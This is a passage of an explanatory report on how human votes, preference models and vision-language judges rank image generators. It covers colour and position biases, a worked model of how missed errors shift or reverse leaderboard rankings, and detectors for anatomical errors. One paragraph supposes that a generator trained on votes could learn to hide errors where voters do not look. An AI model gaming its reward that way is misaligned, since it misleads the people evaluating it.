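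Turning up the colour of an already colourful picture is closer to what happens in a model comparison. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020) showed normal and more saturated versions of 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings to 72 psychology students and 75 students of art or art history. The extra saturation had no major effect on how much the students liked the paintings, but it made the psychology students' other assessments more positive and the art students more confused. The choice of evaluators could therefore affect how a model with vivid colours ranks.

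Reymond and colleagues review earlier research in which people slightly preferred photographs with somewhat more colour than the original, and took higher saturation as a sign of better image quality. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) reviews psychological experiments and reports that more contrast makes pictures more pleasant, while blur or low resolution weakens people's emotional response.

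Sharpness has the most consistent link with quality ratings. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) compared six sets of images that people had scored for quality. Scores generally rose with sharpness in all six, while the patterns for contrast, saturation and brightness were weaker or varied from set to set. This is only a correlation, and in many cases people were probably right to prefer the sharper image. Sharpness becomes a problem if crisp fabric and hair lead evaluators to assume the hands are equally good. None of these experiments tested that, because none sharpened a picture that also contained a fine-detail error.

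*Is the preference of natural versus man-made scenes driven by bottom–up processing*, a study of photographs of scenes, found that simple properties of colour and edges mattered more in faster preference judgments. People comparing generated images may likewise rely more on these properties when they vote after two seconds than after twenty.

The evidence on preference models is more direct, because researchers can easily change one property of an image and rescore it. *Guidance Matters* (2026) varied only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPSv2 and ImageReward each gave significantly higher scores as saturation rose for 14 of the 20.

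The same bias can make a useless technique look like an improvement. Many image generators have a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. High guidance tends to produce oversaturated colours and visible artifacts, but many preference models still score those images higher. Researchers designed a new method that had much the same effect as raising the guidance. On 3,200 prompts, the preference model HPSv2 scored its images above the ordinary method's 67% of the time. That fell to 47% when the ordinary method used an equivalent guidance setting.

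Preference models, however, are poor evidence of what people like. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) used them to train software that fills in missing parts of pictures. Training with HPSv2 could produce harsh brightness, unnaturally vivid colours and too much detail, while PickScore favoured dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. Both models were trained on human choices, so at least one must reflect something other than general human taste.

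### Left, right and nearly identical pictures

When two pictures look equally good, their position on the screen can decide the vote. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) examined 52,043 comparisons of photo quality by 342 people, some of whom voted for the left side almost every time. The researchers checked the website and found that the left button was selected by default, so lazy participants could move on without choosing. An operator can prevent this by leaving both buttons unselected.

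Position can also affect people who are trying to answer properly. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picked the astronomical image that looked most like a reference image. They tended to choose images placed closer to the reference on the page, especially when the options were very similar, though the effect on the results was small. Missed errors probably give position more influence, because two generated pictures look more alike to an evaluator who has missed the error in one of them.

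When the sides are shuffled, careless votes make the difference between models look smaller. Suppose model A would win 60% of careful votes, and a fifth of voters always click left. Shuffling gives A half of those careless votes, so it wins 58% overall and its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 56.

Replacing people with an AI judge may not remove the problem. *EditReward* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on pairs of images where the better one was already known. The model picked the better image 55.3% of the time when it was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right.

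### Taste or a stand-in for quality

A vote for vivid colours may be valid. If customers like saturated pictures, a company choosing a model for its advertisements should know that. The vote is misleading only when the evaluator used colour to judge something they couldn't see or didn't check.

In a study reported by Technology Networks, participants thought that food looked fresher and tastier in more saturated photographs, especially when the food appeared further away. One of the researchers said that viewers can easily imagine the taste of food in a close-up, so they need colour less. Participants seem to have used colour partly as a clue to freshness, because distance should have made less difference if they had simply liked bright colours. That is reasonable with real food, but saturated colours in a generated picture are no evidence that details such as hands are correct.

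An operator can test whether colour sways votes about errors by using two copies of the same picture that differ only in saturation. One group answers the question "Which image do you prefer?" and another answers "Which image has more mistakes that the prompt did not ask for?" A lean towards the vivid copy on the first question reflects taste. Both copies contain the same mistakes, so votes on the second question should split evenly. If 560 of 1,000 people say the duller copy has more mistakes, colour is affecting their judgment, because the result is 6 percentage points from an even split and the margin of error is only about 3. The same test works for sharpness and contrast, although strong sharpening can create visible halos around edges, which people would be right to call mistakes.

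Another approach is to remove pictures with obvious errors before asking people which they prefer. *CSFlow* (2026) did this in two stages. Volunteers first marked single images as correct or incorrect, and only pairs with two correct images went on to a preference vote. This works well for large faults such as distorted objects. But the instructions allowed unreadable small text and unnatural texture, so images with those flaws could still reach the vote, as could images with errors the volunteers missed. An operator using this method should also publish how many of each model's images were removed in the first stage, because a model that ruins half its pictures would otherwise be judged only on the rest.

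How easily a buyer could add the quality that won the votes also matters. Anyone can raise saturation in a few seconds with ordinary software, while repairing a hand takes more skill. A buyer who finds that model A wins mainly on colour may do better with model B and a colour adjustment. Equalizing saturation before the vote would test whether colour explains model A's wins, but would spoil pictures that are muted on purpose.

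Some users want image qualities that most voters reject. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training image models towards one general taste overrides people who ask for something else. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, harsh exposure and similar effects, and used a generator to make a clean version of each subject. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a description that asked for the effect. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15, the clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, even though it lacked the effect.

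Part of the reason may be how HPSv3's developers selected their data. According to Guo, Qian and colleagues, the developers trained the model only on pairs where the evaluators' agreement gave at least 95% confidence in the winner. This removes careless votes and pairs on which people's tastes differ, but it may also remove pairs in which only a few evaluators noticed an error.

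## Calculating how missed errors change a ranking

When evaluators miss errors, attractive faces and vivid colours decide more votes. A simple model of voting can estimate how much this changes two image models' scores and when it reverses their ranking. The inputs below are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, not measurements of real generators.

### A model of one vote

Suppose models A and B each make a picture from the same prompt, and A's picture has $d$ more appeal than B's. An error in a picture lowers its value to the evaluator by $w$ if the evaluator notices it, and does not change its value otherwise. The vote follows the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so if the evaluator values A's picture $x$ more than B's, A wins with probability $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

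Let A have an error in a share $e_A$ of its images and B in a share $e_B$, with at most one error per image. If evaluators notice errors with probability $p$, they notice one in $n_A = p\,e_A$ of A's images and $n_B = p\,e_B$ of B's. A's overall chance of winning is then

$$P = n_A(1-n_B)\,\sigma(d-w) + (1-n_A)\,n_B\,\sigma(d+w) + \big[n_A n_B + (1-n_A)(1-n_B)\big]\,\sigma(d)$$

The three terms cover pairs in which the evaluator notices an error only in A's image, only in B's image, and in both images or neither. When the evaluator notices errors in both images, the penalties cancel and appeal alone decides the vote, as it does when the evaluator notices no error.

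This calculation doesn't account for the fact that appeal varies from prompt to prompt, that some errors are much worse than others, or that an evaluator focused on a beautiful face may be less likely to notice an error in the hand beside it.

### Equal appeal: the gap shrinks

Suppose the two models are equally appealing ($d = 0$), A has errors in 30% of its images and B in 10%, and the penalty for a noticed error is heavy ($w = 2$). A picture with a noticed error then wins only 11.9% of votes against an equally appealing clean picture.

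| What the evaluator notices | Share of pairs if evaluators notice every error | Share of pairs if they notice 30% | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in A's image only | 27% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| An error in B's image only | 7% | 2.7% | 88.1% |
| Errors in both or neither | 66% | 88.5% | 50% |

If evaluators notice every error, A wins 42.4% of votes (0.27 × 0.119 + 0.07 × 0.881 + 0.66 × 0.5). If they notice only 30% of errors, A wins 47.7%. Missing the other 70% shrinks B's lead from about 53 Elo points to 16.

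A smaller gap takes more votes to establish. For the 95% margin of error to be no wider than the gap, the operator needs about 160 votes if evaluators notice every error and about 1,840 if they notice 30% of them. With that many votes, B's lead still has only about an even chance of being statistically significant. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many votes, 330 and 3,750 respectively.

When the two models' images are equally appealing apart from their errors, the vote split's distance from even is proportional to the noticing rate $p$, so the number of votes needed to detect a difference grows with $1/p^2$. Halving the noticing rate quadruples the number of votes needed.

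### Higher appeal: the order reverses

Now suppose A's pictures are also slightly more attractive, with $d = 0.3$, and everything else stays the same. On clean images alone, A would win 57.4% of votes, a lead of 52 Elo points. Across all images, A wins 48.4% of votes if evaluators notice every error but 54.7% if they notice 30% of them, so the missed errors wrongly put A first.

| Noticing rate | A's votes, equal appeal | A's lead in Elo points | A's votes, A more appealing | A's lead in Elo points |
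|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.4% | −53 | 48.4% | −11 |
| 80% | 43.9% | −43 | 50.2% | +1 |
| 60% | 45.4% | −32 | 52.0% | +14 |
| 30% | 47.7% | −16 | 54.7% | +33 |
| 10% | 49.2% | −5 | 56.5% | +46 |

The order changes at a noticing rate of about 0.82. So with these inputs, evaluators who catch four errors in five still put A first, by a hair. A rough estimate of the crossover is

$$p^* \approx \frac{d}{w\,(e_A - e_B)}$$

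which gives 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The true figure is higher because the logistic curve flattens out. Once an image is well behind, further penalties cost it few additional votes.

A reversal is possible only if A's lead in appeal, $d$, is between 0 and about 0.38, or 65 Elo points. With no lead, A loses at any noticing rate, and with a larger one it wins even when evaluators notice every error. The penalty for a noticed error also has to be large enough. With $w = 1$, A would win 52.4% of votes even at full noticing, so the ranking would not reverse. Raising the penalty increases B's lead only up to a limit. Even if an image with a noticed error always lost to a clean one, B's lead at equal appeal could not exceed 70 Elo points, because two-thirds of pairs have errors in both images or in neither.

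Collecting more votes helps identify the better model if missed errors have only shrunk the gap between the two models, but if they have reversed it, more votes make the wrong ranking look more certain. The table shows the chance that B finishes ahead when evaluators notice 30% of errors, assuming that votes are independent.

| Votes | Chance that B finishes ahead, equal appeal | Chance that B finishes ahead, A more appealing |
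|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Practically zero |

For a buyer who wants errors to count, B is the better model in both columns. If the two models are equally appealing, a large vote will almost certainly show this. If A is more appealing, B can realistically come out ahead only by chance in a small sample. At 10,000 votes, A leads by 26 to 40 points (the confidence interval), but it would trail by 11 if voters noticed every error. Sampling noise doesn't explain A's lead, which accurately measures what inattentive voters prefer, and some buyers only need to know that.

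### When one model's errors are harder to find

The calculation so far assumes that evaluators notice the same share of both models' errors. In practice, one model might fail mostly on hands and faces, while the other merges straps and garbles distant shop signs, details that evaluators seldom inspect. To account for this, each model gets its own noticing rate, $p_A$ or $p_B$, so the numbers of noticed errors are $n_A = p_A e_A$ and $n_B = p_B e_B$.

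Suppose models A and B both have errors in 20% of their images and are equally appealing. Evaluators notice 80% of B's errors but only 20% of A's, because A's are small or near the edge of the frame, so they see errors in 16% of B's images and 4% of A's. A wins 54.6% of votes and leads by 32 points, even though the two models make errors equally often.

The model with more errors can also rank first even if its images are no more appealing. In the earlier example, A had errors in three times as many images as B. If evaluators notice 20% of A's errors and 80% of B's, they see errors in 6% of A's images and 8% of B's, and A leads by 5 points instead of trailing by 53. When the two models' images are equally appealing, the model with more errors ranks first whenever the noticing rates differ by a larger factor than the error rates.

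Training on votes may lead a generator to move errors to places where voters don't look, because it gains as much from this as from removing them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and there is no direct evidence of how often it does.

An operator who measures one noticing rate for both models would not see whether evaluators miss one model's errors more often than the other's. The operator should calculate a separate rate for each model, using planted errors that resemble that model's typical mistakes.

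### Correcting the result

If inspectors have checked the images, the operator can separate the effects of appeal and errors by grouping the pairs according to which images contain errors. In the example where A is more appealing, 63% of pairs contain no error. A wins 57.4% of these at any noticing rate, which shows its lead in appeal. In the 27% of pairs where only A's image has an error, A wins 44.8% of votes if evaluators notice 30% of errors, but only 15.4% if they notice all of them.

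The operator can then recalculate the result with a penalty that suits the buyer. For a ranking of many models, the operator first adds a term to the Bradley-Terry fit that records which image contains an error, much as Arena added one for position. The fitted term will be small because it averages over voters who saw the error and voters who didn't. In the equal-appeal example, it would be about 0.47 instead of 2. The operator then replaces it with the larger penalty and recomputes the scores. This doesn't correct for errors that the inspectors missed.

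If no images have been inspected for errors, the operator can run the same comparison under two sets of conditions, use planted errors to measure the share of errors that evaluators notice in each, and extend the trend. If A wins 54.7% of votes when evaluators notice 30% of errors and 52.0% when they notice 60%, a straight line through the two results predicts that A would win 48.4% if they noticed every error, which matches the exact calculation. Extending the line magnifies sampling error, so the operator would need about 26,000 votes under each set of conditions to show that A would fall below 50%. The method also assumes that the conditions change only how many errors people notice, but larger pictures, for example, may also make good texture more appealing.

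### Gaps on current leaderboards

Most gaps between neighbouring models on real leaderboards are much smaller than the shifts in these examples. On 16 December 2025, the models ranked fifth to ninth on Arena were within 8 points of each other. The scores at the top have since spread out, but some groups of models further down are still close together.

| Leaderboard | Ranks | Distance from highest to lowest score |
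|---|---|---|
| Arena, 16 December 2025 | 5 to 9 | 8 points |
| Arena, autumn 2026 | 5 to 9 | 64 points |
| Arena, autumn 2026 | 14 to 19 | 10 points |
| Arena, autumn 2026 | 50 to 58 | 8 points |
| Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 | 21 to 30 | 9 points |

Arena's autumn leaderboard has 86 models, and the median gap between adjacent models is 3 points. In the equal-appeal example, missed errors cut B's lead by 37 points. Only two of the leaderboard's 85 gaps are larger than that, and one of them separates the top six models from the rest. A model in 50th place that gained 37 points would tie with the one in 35th.

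Neighbours on a leaderboard may have error rates much closer together than 30% and 10%. But with the same penalty and equal appeal, a difference of less than 2 percentage points in error rates would be enough to move the gap between two models' scores by 3 points if evaluators noticed 30% of errors instead of all of them. A difference of between 5 and 6 percentage points would move the gap by 10 points, which is the distance between ranks 14 and 19.

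The modelled shifts are also large compared with the gain from one model version to the next. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the new model scored 79 points higher than its predecessor overall and 91 points higher on prompts that ask for lettering. A 37-point shift is nearly half of the overall gain. The 124-point lead in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* was larger than either gain, but it came from match-ups that were designed to be lopsided.

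Scores on real leaderboards can move further than this within months. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 1,265 points each. 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), a Chinese news report of 11 June, gives the same score for the HiDream model, after more than 4,000 comparisons. By autumn, GPT Image 1.5 had 1,105 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, and the HiDream model was in 28th place with 1,020.

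The new 85-point gap between the two models matters more than the general drop in scores, which means little. Sampling error is about 10 points for a model with 4,000 votes, so it can't explain the gap. The earlier page described blind votes by users of a public site, whereas the firm now uses screened evaluators and a minimum viewing time. The prompts have probably changed too, and nobody has separated the possible causes. If the new voting conditions caused even part of the shift, they matter more than most of the gaps on the board.

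### Filtered prompts and category rankings

Arena's scores spread apart after it removed a source of noise. In February 2026, the site began using a language model to find prompts that don't properly ask for an image. After it removed about 15% of prompts and recalculated the scores, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them.

We would expect this if votes on those prompts were close to random. If 15% of votes are random, a real lead of 100 points appears as 84. Random votes don't favour any model, so they shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. Missed errors have a similar effect when the models' images are equally appealing.

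Arena considers the filtered ranking more stable and reliable. The wider spread suggests that the remaining votes are less random, but it doesn't show that voters are noticing more errors. The scores would also spread apart if voters all favoured the same lighting and missed the same errors.

Arena introduced seven prompt categories after analysing more than 4 million prompts. A prompt can fall into more than one category. About 43% of prompts fall under photorealistic and cinematic images, compared with about 10% under 3D imaging, so the overall score depends heavily on how well a model imitates photographs and film. In data from 28 January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. FLUX.2 [dev] did well on product design, art and lettering but poorly on portraits.

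Which of two models leads can depend on the category. On 9 April, Microsoft's best model led Reve's by 47 points in the Portraits category of Arena (2026) but trailed it by 35 in Text Rendering. Both gaps are well outside the margin of error. Microsoft's model also led by 41 points in the Photorealistic category. A change in the mix of prompts could therefore reverse the two models' overall order even if the models stayed the same.

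Voters probably catch the most fine-detail errors in the Text Rendering category, because people who asked for particular words can check whether the image contains them. But they still vote on the whole picture, so a handsome poster with one misspelled word may win. No category covers errors in hands, straps or shadows.

### A checklist for published rankings

1. Is the gap larger than its margin of error? To combine two independent margins, square them, add them and take the square root. On Arena's autumn board, MAI-Image-2.7 has 1,387 ± 12 points and the next model 1,382 ± 4. The margin on their 5-point gap is about 13, so the order is uncertain. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's results, treats gaps within the margin of error as ties.

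2. Are the scores settled? Arena marks a model as preliminary if it was tested anonymously before release and hasn't yet collected enough new votes. On 9 September, The Rundown AI found two new OpenAI models in first and second place with about 3,000 votes each, against 78,731 for GPT-Image-2, and either newcomer could have been first. By 29 November, one led the other by 31 points in the Art category of Arena. Arena also revised GPT-Image-2's score two weeks after listing it, to reflect votes from the site's full user base.

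3. How large were the images, and how long did evaluators look? If the operator doesn't publish this, assume that some people voted within seconds on a phone.

4. What was the question? A ranking by preference doesn't measure errors, even if the leaderboard describes it as a ranking of quality.

5. Who voted, and how many votes did each person cast? A few busy voters may account for much of the result.

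6. How did the operator treat ties, "both are bad" votes and unsuitable prompts? A large share of "both are bad" votes is a reason to look at the images.

7. Is there a category close to the intended use? Its ranking is more relevant than the overall one, though it has fewer votes and wider margins.

8. Has the method changed? Since 26 October 2026, Arena's image ranking has included votes from its agent mode, in which an AI system carries out longer tasks. People there may look at pictures differently. Scores from before and after such a change are not directly comparable.

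9. Does the operator publish a noticing rate or an error count for each model? If not, and errors matter for the intended use, a lead of less than about 40 points is weak grounds for choosing a model. That threshold comes from the illustrative inputs above, so a buyer who knows the real error rates should recalculate it. A careful inspection of 100 full-size images from each candidate is a cheap way to estimate those rates. If inspectors find errors in 30 images from one model and 10 from the other, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of about 11 either way.

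## Using software to find errors

People can carefully inspect 100 images from each model, but rarely every image in a large comparison. A program can check them all. Most error detectors use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Simply showing the model an image and asking whether anything is wrong with it often works poorly, so researchers have built systems around these models or trained them on images in which people have marked the errors.

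### How ArtifactLens works

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, built a detector for errors in human anatomy from existing vision-language models, without retraining them. With the picture of the woman hailing a taxi, it would work like this:

1. Several checkers each receive a copy of the picture. Each covers one kind of error, such as a deformed hand, a deformed face or a missing leg.
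2. An object-finding program crops the picture for each checker. The hand checker gets close-ups of hands, with a margin of half the hand's width on each side. The face checker gets faces, and the limb checkers get whole people.
3. Each checker sends every crop, along with the full picture, to the vision-language model and asks a yes-or-no question. The request includes ten example images that people have already labelled.
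4. If the answer is "yes" for any crop from any checker, the detector reports an error in the image.

The example images resemble the one under test. They can also come in pairs, a faulty image with a similar clean one, so that the error is the main difference between the two. Leaving out the examples lowered scores by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing the separate checkers with one general question lowered them by only 0.05. An operator with a small budget could therefore keep the examples and replace the checkers with the general question.

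Flagging an image when any checker flags it catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If seven checkers each wrongly flag 5% of clean images, independently of one another, together they wrongly flag about 30%. A group photo also has more chances of a false alarm than a portrait because it produces more crops.

### Results on five benchmarks

Burgess and colleagues tested the detector on five collections of generated images in which people had labelled anatomical errors. Their main measure, F1, combines recall, the share of faulty images that the detector flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

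$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The false-alarm rates in the table are estimated from the error rates listed for the five collections, which average 68%. HADM was the best of the fine-tuned detectors, which researchers had trained on large sets of labelled errors.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Clean images flagged (estimate) |
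|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaided | 0.217 | 14% | 81% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unaided | 0.560 | 44% | 82% | 20% |
| HADM | 0.758 | 76% | 77% | 47% |
| ArtifactLens with GPT-4o | 0.802 | 87% | 77% | 55% |
| ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.817 | 91% | 76% | 61% |
| Flagging every image | 0.807 | 100% | 68% | 100% |

ArtifactLens beat the fine-tuned detectors using at most 5,000 labelled images per collection, while the others used tens or hundreds of thousands. With 400 images, it still scored 0.744.

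F1 is a poor guide here because, when two-thirds of the images contain an error, a program that flags everything scores almost as well as the best detector (last row). The sensitivity measure $d'$ from the section on evaluators corrects for how readily a detector flags images. By rough calculation, ArtifactLens raised $d'$ from 0.4 to 1.0 for GPT-4o and from 0.7 to 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while HADM's was 0.8. ArtifactLens therefore made the models better at telling faulty images from clean ones, but much of the rise in F1 came from flagging more images of both kinds.

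Errors in anatomy are also easier for software to detect than other errors. Burgess and colleagues used the same approach of example images and instruction-writing on other errors, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the F1 was 0.68 for malformed animals, 0.53 for impossible interactions between objects and 0.40 for malformed objects. These scores may be low partly because such errors are rarer in the test images. Still, a strap that merges into a jacket falls into the last two groups, so this detector is probably weakest on errors that people also tend to miss.

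### Why unaided models answer "no error"

Unaided, GPT-4o missed 86% of the faulty images, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, missed 99%. Burgess and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training probably included few labelled errors, the errors take up little of the picture, and the models are biased against rare answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was very cautious when the researchers asked it to write instructions for finding errors. 96% of the instructions told the detector to report an error only when it was very confident, and none encouraged it to report doubtful cases. When the researchers requested a range of confidence thresholds, 74% of the instructions were lenient and the average F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.780, partly because F1 favors frequent flagging.

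A model's prior knowledge may also override what is in the picture. Nearly every hand in its training data has five fingers, so "a normal hand" is usually correct. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* describes a portrait with a six-fingered hand that a vision-language model judged plausible even after the researchers had highlighted the hand.

According to *HandEval* (2025), general measures of image quality typically assess the whole picture and do poorly on generated hands, which usually occupy only a small part of it.

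### When ten people disagree about a hand

To find out how subjective the labels are, Burgess and colleagues had ten people check 600 images from three of the collections for deformed hands. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.64 between pairs of reviewers.

The reviewers also disagreed with the people who had labelled the collections. By majority vote, the ten reviewers flagged only 62% of the images labelled as having a faulty hand, and 19% of the images they flagged were labelled as clean. Their F1 was 0.70, so a detector that always agreed with the majority would get the same score.

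ArtifactLens's higher score is weak evidence that it detects errors better than people do. It had examples from each collection, so it could learn what that collection's labellers counted as an error. Its score also covers the whole body, while the reviewers judged only hands.

The paper shows twelve images on which the reviewers split five to five, so half of them would disagree with whichever label each image was given. In some, the hand is tiny, blurred or partly hidden, and in one it is slightly too big. Another shows a robot with deformed hands, although the instructions asked about human hands.

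If 10% of a test set consists of images like these, a detector that gets all the others right will still match the labels only about 95% of the time, and two equally good detectors could easily differ by a percentage point on 600 images. Publishing the share of people who flagged each image and scoring detectors separately on the clear cases would be more informative.

### Pairs judged on anatomy alone

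People who judge which of two bodies is drawn better don't have to decide how bad a hand must be to count as faulty. Käs, Schönherr and Leibe, in *We Still See Broken Limbs*, used this kind of comparison for BACON, a set of 10,002 labelled pairs. Ten people aged 21 to 56 compared images made from the same prompts by versions of Stable Diffusion and by Flux.1, and picked the one with more correct anatomy. They were told to ignore beauty and how well the image matched the prompt. About half of the prompts came from ChatGPT and included unusual poses and scenes with several people.

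The evaluators expressed no preference in 33% of the labels. As with ties in ordinary votes, they may have missed a difference in some of these cases. In a separate set of labels, the errors in some of the images are graded on a four-level scale.

Käs and colleagues first tried to predict these choices with pose detection, which locates a person's joints and gives each one a confidence score. Malformed limbs should lower the scores. But people preferred the image with the higher confidence in at most 59% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. One likely reason is that an arm can have a clear elbow and wrist but a malformed hand.

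Programs trained on the BACON labels did better. The supplement to *We Still See Broken Limbs* compares the best program's average score for each generation method with how often people preferred that method's images to those of plain SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. The reported correlation is 0.94, but it is based on only eight methods, one of which used the program's score to choose its images. It also doesn't show how often the program is right about a single pair.

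Käs and colleagues also used the labels to improve a generator. They trained SDXL on the pairs, had it make ten images per prompt, and kept the one with the best score. Severe anatomical errors fell to 4.1%, lower than the rate for the much larger Flux.1. Picking the best of ten can greatly reduce errors. If half of a model's images for a prompt had severe errors, independently of each other, all ten would have them only 0.1% of the time. The remaining errors probably come from prompts on which the model nearly always fails, or from mistakes in the scoring. Someone comparing models should find out whether a product selects its images this way, because making ten images takes about ten times as much computing as making one.

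### Vision-language models as judges of anatomy

Käs and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a judge in a small pilot. It often described malformed people as anatomically correct, including some whom the human labellers had called completely deformed. Shown two images, it frequently picked the one with the worse errors, and even when it chose correctly, its explanations missed the main fault. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and give no success rate.

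Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on newer models in *SalArt-VQA*. In April 2026, they tested 20 vision-language models on 475 generated images, each with one conspicuous error, and 356 similar real photographs. They asked the models whether each image had an error, which part it was in, which of several boxes contained it and which description fitted it.

| Judge | Faulty images flagged | Real photographs passed | All four answers right on faulty images |
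|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

The people scored nearly perfectly partly because of how the researchers chose the images. Three reviewers had to agree on every error, which excluded ambiguous cases, such as a hand that five out of ten people would call wrong.

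For some models, the yes-or-no answer is a poor measure of what they can detect. The two Gemini models' results differ greatly in the table, but $d'$ is about 2.5 for both, meaning they could tell faulty images from photographs about equally well. The larger model reported errors far more readily. GPT-5.4 may also have detected more than its 4.6% suggests, since it sometimes picked the right box after answering that there was no error.

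Real photographs are a weak test of a model that will be used to compare image generators, because all the images it checks will be generated. Zhang and colleagues told the models to treat real photographs as free of errors, so a model could pass one by recognizing it as a photograph, without checking the hands. They also tested the models on 119 generated images that they had used to make faulty versions by redrawing one body part. They asked about the same suspected errors in these originals, where the right answer was always "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 answered all three location and description questions correctly for 96% of the photographs but 0.8% of the originals. Both Gemini models in the table scored zero on the originals.

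A model can also correctly report that an image contains an error but give the wrong location. In one example, a man holding a banana has a malformed hand. Several models reported an error, but most pointed to the wrong place, and one identified the end of the banana as the error.

A judge can still be useful for comparing models if its mistakes affect them equally. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to judge images from 500 prompts, and it agreed with people 82% of the time. People found errors in 45.2% of images from FLUX.1 and 26.8% from a retrained version, while Gemini found them in 41.7% and 28.9%. Both rated the retrained version better, but the gap was 18.4 points in the human judgments and 12.8 in Gemini's. For the older SDXL, Gemini flagged 87.3% of images and people 97.5%. Gemini's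 instructions were to ignore minor errors and background figures and to answer "No" if unsure, which probably contributed to the misses.

Showing a judge two images at once may make it less accurate. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of real and generated faces, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell below 50% when a real photograph appeared beside the generated one. This test measured recognition of generated faces, so it is only indirect evidence about finding errors, but it is a reason to try judging one image at a time.

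### Marked regions and inherited misses

A detector that locates errors needs training data that records where they are. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* describes a dataset of 27,507 marked regions in 6,025 images from more than 20 generators, an average of 4.6 per image. Several people independently marked the centre of each error, chose one of 12 categories and described the fault. A circle of fixed size represents each region, as in the data from Liang and colleagues.

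Training on these marks helped models name the type of error in a marked region. Without this training, GPT-5 was correct 61% of the time, while much smaller models reached about 80% after training. The regions were already marked, so this test doesn't measure how well the models find errors by themselves.

Hands account for 46.8% of the marks and faces for 15.7%. Generators draw many bad hands, but people also look at hands and faces first, and the data don't show how much each cause contributes. A detector trained on these marks will learn to look in the same places as the annotators.

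This appears to have happened already with the data from Liang and colleagues, whose annotators marked too many faces and hands. *Agentic Retoucher* reports that the program trained on those marks overemphasizes faces and limbs. The paper promotes a competing program and illustrates the point with only a few pictures, but the bias it describes is the one we would expect. Programs trained on votes can inherit other biases, such as the preference for attractive faces.

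Testing a detector against annotators' labels gives misleading scores when the annotators missed errors. Suppose a set of images contains 100 errors and the annotators marked 60. A detector that finds exactly those 60 gets a perfect score, despite missing 40. A better detector that finds the 60 and another 20 scores only 75% on precision, because the extra 20 count as false alarms. Some of ArtifactLens's apparent false alarms may also be real errors that the annotators missed. To find out, someone would have to inspect a sample of the images that ArtifactLens flagged and the annotators passed.

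Deliberately adding errors to images partly avoids the problem of missed errors, because each error's location is known in advance. Li and colleagues made about 25,000 image pairs by redrawing part of a good image or altering the skeleton that guided its pose. Training FLUX.1 on the resulting data cut its error rate from 41.7% to 29.3%, according to Gemini 3 Pro. The same training method reduced the rate only to 41.5% when it used pairs ranked by an automatic reward score.

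But when 11 annotators screened the pairs, the selection again depended on which errors people notice. They kept 10,652 pairs and discarded, among others, those in which they couldn't clearly identify the error. This makes sense for training a generator to please people, but the discarded pairs might have been the most useful ones for training a detector to find what people overlook. Shadows that point in inconsistent directions are similarly unlikely to enter any training set that depends on people noticing them.

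### Dividing the work between software and people

Software can check every image without tiring, and people can reject its false alarms, so it makes sense to have software flag regions that may contain errors and people confirm them. Zhang and colleagues built part of their test set this way, with a small vision-language model flagging likely errors in the redrawn images and people making the final decision.

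How much work this saves depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose an operator has 1,000 images from each of two models, with errors in 30% of A's images and 10% of B's. The first detector in the table has roughly the rates estimated for ArtifactLens, and the second has those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on conspicuous errors and real photographs. The second detector's rates are probably too optimistic for ordinary generated images.

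| Detector | A's images flagged | B's images flagged | Images for people to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 91%, wrongly flags 61% | 70% | 64% | 1,340 of 2,000 |
| Catches 83%, wrongly flags 7% | 30% | 15% | 444 of 2,000 |

With the second detector, people check 444 images. At 20 seconds each, that takes about two and a half hours, whereas marking all 2,000 images at 200 seconds each would take 111 hours.

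The table also shows why nobody should publish raw flag counts as error rates. The true gap between the models is 20 percentage points, but the first detector shrinks it to 6. If a detector catches a share $H$ of faulty images and wrongly flags a share $F$ of clean ones, and it flags a share $q$ of a model's images, then the model's error rate is

$$e = \frac{q - F}{H - F}$$

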